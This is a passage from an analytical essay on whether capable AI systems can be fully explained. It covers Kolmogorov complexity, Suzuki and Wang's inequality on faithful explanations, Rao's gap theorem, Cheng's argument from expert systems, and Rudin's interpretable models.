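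Complexity alone doesn't make a predictor opaque. An encyclopaedia has high Kolmogorov complexity because it contains so many unrelated facts, but anyone can read an entry. Legg's theorem supports the view that a very general predictor must contain a lot of information, but it doesn't limit how much of that information a person could understand.

### Why the shortest description looks like noise

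Although complex things can be readable, being compact doesn't guarantee readability, as compressed files show. A compressor can use any pattern in a file to shorten it. In English text, for example, E is much more common than Z, and U nearly always follows Q. A good compressor gives common letters short codes and leaves out what a reader could predict, so the 0s and 1s in the compressed file look random.

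The shortest program that produces an object provably has almost no pattern left in it. If the program had a much shorter description, the instruction "expand this description and run the result" would produce the same object from fewer bits, so the original program would not be the shortest.

Compression removes patterns that people rely on to understand a description. Programmers give similar parts similar names, repeat a definition where a reader may have forgotten it, and keep separate jobs apart even when they could share code. FunSearch's clearer program was the longer one. Compression does little harm to very short descriptions, which is why the program that prints 0101… is easy to read even though it is nearly the shortest possible. A description of a million bits can lose many more of the patterns that help readers.

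Understanding may still be possible, because a compressed object always has longer equivalents, and one of them may be readable. Anyone with the right software can expand a compressed file, but nobody knows what the expanded version of a trained network would look like or how to get it.

### An inequality for faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate performance and explanation in a single inequality. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output the AI might give, to any desired precision. They also require the explanation to be short, since nobody can take in one that is too long to read, but they don't try to define readability beyond that.

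The proof uses the explanation to compress correct outputs. A sender knows the correct output, while a receiver has only the input. The sender first transmits the explanation, which the receiver uses to calculate how likely the AI is to give each possible output. The sender then only has to indicate which output is correct, using shorter codes for outputs the AI is more likely to give. For example, if the AI gives four outputs with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, their codes can be 0, 10, 110 and 111. In general, an output with probability *Q* takes about log₂(1/*Q*) bits.

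This is a two-part code, with the explanation as one part and the data the AI left unpredicted as the other. Since the two parts together are enough to reconstruct the output *y* from the input *x*, they can't be shorter than the shortest description of *y* for someone who already has *x*:

length of explanation + log₂(1/*Q*) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*)

Here *C*(*y* | *x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *y* given *x*. The full version has two small corrections, a constant for the decoding program and a few bits to mark where the explanation ends. The inequality also holds for averages over many inputs and outputs.

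Suppose that the shortest description of a correct output takes 4,000 bits:

| Probability the AI gives the correct output | Bits needed to identify the output | Minimum length of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 4,000 | None |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 | 3,000 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 4,000 bits |

A better AI needs a longer explanation, because the explanation must account for whatever the AI gets right without help. Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness, and think those who govern AI should assume every explanation is incomplete.

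The inequality is sound, and it is more general than earlier results about particular kinds of explanation, such as decision trees. It applies to any form of explanation and to every AI that performs the task well, including those not yet built. Whether it implies that explanations must be unreadable depends on the values of its terms.

### How long must the outputs be?

In the table above, even a perfect AI needs an explanation of only 4,000 bits, or about 570 characters. The minimum explanation is never much longer than the output, because a program can always contain the output and print it. By this inequality, a 500-word reply never requires an explanation much longer than 500 words.

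Suzuki and Wang put the most a person can read at about 4 billion bits a year, based on 238 words a minute, day and night. They compare this with a model's weights, which take up 56 billion bits for a small model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits each. But the weights are only one completely faithful explanation, possibly far longer than necessary, while the inequality concerns the shortest. They never compare reading capacity with the inequality itself. A single output would have to contain about 125 million words, more than 200 times as many as *War and Peace*, before the inequality implied an explanation that took more than a year to read. That figure assumes text with no redundancy, and ordinary English would have to be several times longer.

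The inequality is stronger when applied to many answers together. An explanation of the whole AI has to work for every input, so we can treat a million questions as one long input and their answers as one long output. Suzuki and Wang note only that an explanation of the whole AI must be about as long as the longest explanation for any single input, which is a much weaker requirement.

Suppose an AI has memorized a random ten-digit telephone number for each of 125 million people. Together the numbers contain just over 4 billion bits, and the AI gives each number with certainty. A completely faithful explanation must therefore contain all of these bits, which would take a person more than a year to read.

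But this AI is easy to understand without reading the directory, because it only looks up names in it. The inequality measures how much information a system contains that a short program couldn't compute, and a system can contain a lot of information in a form that people can follow. Suzuki and Wang use a similar example to show that their inequality can impose a real constraint. In their example, the correct output is always the same patternless string. An AI that had stored the string would be even simpler than the one that looks up names.

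A system can also be opaque when it has little knowledge in this sense. A short program can rebuild Thompson's endgame table from the rules of chess, so the inequality permits a completely faithful explanation about a page long. The masters in Toronto would have learned nothing from that page about the ideas behind the defence. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they ignored how long an explanation takes to run. Much of the opacity in chess and in the Pythagorean triples proof comes from the computation needed to get from a short description to its results.

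The remaining question is whether real environments are complex enough. Suzuki and Wang say that calculating this is practically impossible. Their hypothesis is that perhaps no short program can generate good text, since nobody could write a program that did so before large language models. By itself, this is another failed search, which doesn't prove that no short program exists. The hypothesis is still plausible because good text draws on so many separate facts, but that is the same reason that applied to the directory.

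The result therefore limits only complete understanding. "It looks up the number" is an excellent partial explanation, but it would fail as a completely faithful one because nobody could use it to predict a single digit. Suzuki and Wang leave measuring partial faithfulness to future work.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao's main result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is about how complex an explanation is relative to the model it explains, not relative to the task. An explanation whose Kolmogorov complexity is significantly lower than the model's must give a different answer from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model, so the model could not have been more complex.

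This nearly restates the definition. Also, the complexity in question is the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour, which may be tiny compared with the number of weights. If Flint's imagined network sorted every list correctly, insertion sort would completely explain its behaviour, however large the network was.

The theorem guarantees only one exception, and an account with exceptions may be good enough. For example, the rule "give the position of the smaller number" describes the behaviour of ARC's ten-weight network except about once in 13,000 tries, when the network makes a mistake. Such mistakes raise a model's complexity without improving its performance, so the theorem doesn't connect complexity with capability. Suzuki and Wang's inequality does connect them, because it starts from the correct outputs.

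Rao's further results on partial understanding are uneven. One concerns smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with the input. You can approximate such a function by dividing the range of each input into steps and listing one answer for each combination. With ten steps per input, three inputs give 1,000 combinations and twenty give 10²⁰. The length of this list is only an upper limit on the length of an explanation. The average of twenty inputs is just as smooth, and its description fits on one line. Rao also gives a lower limit for every smooth function, which can't be right, because a function that always gives the same answer is smooth and trivial to explain.

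Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to cover inputs close to a given one. Suppose a credit score changes by at most two points for each £1,000 of income. For applicants within £500 of a given income, a single number gives the score to within one point. The applicant learns that very similar people get very similar scores, but not what the score depends on. So an explanation can be simple and locally accurate but provide little understanding.

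Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error. The gap theorem does not by itself establish this, because one exception in 13,000 might well be negligible. Whether it is depends on which inputs the explanation gets wrong and what happens as a result.

### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues from the history of AI. In the 1980s engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into if–then rules. These programs worked in some narrow fields but never came close to what language models can do. Cheng's argument runs as follows:

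1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. The explanation would be a set of readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
3. Any set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models, as decades of experience have shown.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

The argument is weak because "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4, from every possible set of readable rules to only the sets that people have written. The history shows that specialists could not state everything they knew and that engineers could not supply the rest. This leaves open whether an adequate set of rules exists. Researchers who extract rules from a trained model also have a source that the engineers of the 1980s lacked.

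The same reasoning would have ruled out Strassen's algorithm, a readable method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications. Before Strassen published it, every known readable method used eight, so someone could have argued that a method using seven would have to be unreadable.

Even if the argument worked, it would not establish the claim in Cheng's title. If no set of rules covers everything a model does, the part left over still need not be the valuable part. It could consist of mistakes, as in ARC's ten-weight network, or of clutter that only adds to the error, as in Nanda and colleagues' network.

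Cheng also gives a reason why the rules should be impossible to write. In an ancient Chinese story, a cook called Ding cuts up an ox perfectly but cannot tell anyone how. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, and so on. Cheng holds that language cannot capture variables that all affect one another continuously, because it consists of separate symbols. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe anything, but later calls a full description impossible in principle.

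The earlier position is stronger. Mathematicians routinely describe variables that affect one another continuously. Newton's law of gravity, for example, describes in a single formula how the planets all pull on each other at every moment. A language model also runs on digital computers, so its weights and the instructions for using them already form a complete description in discrete symbols. The obstacle is that this description is too long and disorganized for a person to use.

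Cheng also argues that machines can't provide the explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully describing itself, and a larger model would itself need explaining. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove. It doesn't rule out complete self-description, and writing a program that prints its own complete code is a standard student exercise. The larger model would not need explaining if people could check its explanations independently, much as a simple checker can confirm a SAT solver's proof without anyone trusting the solver.

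The remaining argument is from experience. People with money and strong incentives spent decades trying to write down expert knowledge, and they mostly failed. That is fair evidence that nobody will write the rules of a language model from scratch, but much weaker evidence about what researchers can learn from a finished model. Cheng mentions Wolfram's argument from computational irreducibility as a similar intuition, and accepts that partial, local understanding is possible and worth pursuing for safety. So this argument, too, counts only against complete explanations.

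Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, reaches a similar conclusion through the philosophy of language. If engineers built rigid rules into a network to make it explainable, they would remove the flexibility that made it useful, and old-fashioned AI would do just as well. This is true of rules the network has to obey, but it doesn't follow for rules that only describe what the network already does, since those don't restrict it.

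Demichelis gives a better argument against wanting complete explanations. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, mapmakers produce a map of an empire as large as the empire itself, and later generations find it useless. A map is useful because it leaves things out. Demichelis also quotes the inventors of LIME, a popular tool for explaining single decisions, who doubted that an explanation could often be completely faithful "unless it is the complete description of the model itself". On this view, explanations are normally incomplete, and people should judge them by whether they leave out anything that matters.

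### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations by asking for models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that for many problems a model can be both accurate and readable. Her reason is that a great many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

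Her best-known example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial program that some American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can take more than a hundred pieces of information into account, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues had a program search for short lists of rules. One list predicts an arrest within two years in three cases:

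- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules are the whole model, so a defendant can understand it completely, check the rules in a few seconds, and point out an error in the record.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality helps to explain why this was possible. If 7,000 defendants each either are or aren't arrested again, the outcomes contain at most 7,000 bits. A predictor that is right about 65 per cent of the time, and whose confidence matches its accuracy, leaves about 6,540 of those bits unpredicted. The explanation therefore has to contain at most 460 bits, or one line of text. When nobody can predict the outcomes well, there is little predictive information for a complicated model to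 capture.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for data with a modest number of meaningful columns and noisy outcomes. Medical records, loan applications and court files often fit this description, and many important decisions depend on them. In later work with Lesia Semenova and others, Rudin argued that noise tends to make simple models competitive.

The evidence on harder tasks is more limited. For images, Rudin's group built ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from its training pictures. A user can see, for example, that it chose a species because of the head and the wing. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. But an ordinary deep network still decides which parts look alike, so people can read only the last step, as with Steerling's concept layer. Adrian Hoffmann and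 colleagues showed in 2021 that changes too small for people to notice could make ProtoPNet match parts that look nothing alike.

For language models, having many equally good models may not help us find a short one. If a task requires billions of bits of facts, every model that performs it well must contain them, so none of the good models is short. One of them might still be much better organized than the rest. Gao and colleagues' sparse models show that small language models have equally good, more readable alternatives, though these require a very large amount of computing. Flint's reply to Rudin also applies here, since a complex system can come with a simple manual.

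### Explanatory optimism and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the general methods that networks learn. It doesn't require the model to be simple, and it doesn't cover memorized facts, so the telephone directory is not a counterexample. The conjecture could be true even though a completely faithful explanation of the model would be far too long to read.

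One argument that capable systems need not be opaque is that the methods networks learn come from regularities in the world. The positions of an ideal pendulum over a whole day would fill a long table, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. People have been good at finding such equations. If networks pick up the same regularities, people should be able to understand their methods too.

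Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. Most of these could just be unfamiliar, as logarithms once were. A concept would be alien in a stronger sense if nobody could learn it, however good the teaching. The conjecture is true only if the methods networks learn depend on few or no such concepts.

People have learned some unfamiliar concepts. Grandmasters improved on puzzles built around AlphaZero's ideas, and the networks that multiply became understandable once someone arranged the numbers by exponent. But such successes are a biased sample, because a concept that nobody can learn would look the same in a study as one that nobody has studied for long enough. Both would be unlabeled features. Researchers can prove that a concept is learnable by teaching it to someone, but they have no comparable way to prove that it is unlearnable.

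One argument for optimism is that people have no fixed limit on what they can work out. With paper and enough time, a person can carry out any computation that a computer can. The physicist David Deutsch, on whom Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw, holds that people can therefore understand anything that can be understood. But a person can follow every step without seeing why the steps work, and Michie's human window depends on that difference.

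Time also limits how much of a network people can understand. Suppose a network uses a million concepts and each takes an hour to learn. At 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 500 years. A team of 500 could learn them all in one year by dividing them up, as biologists divide up the study of the body, but each member would know only a five-hundredth of the network, and the team would still have to work out how the concepts fit together.
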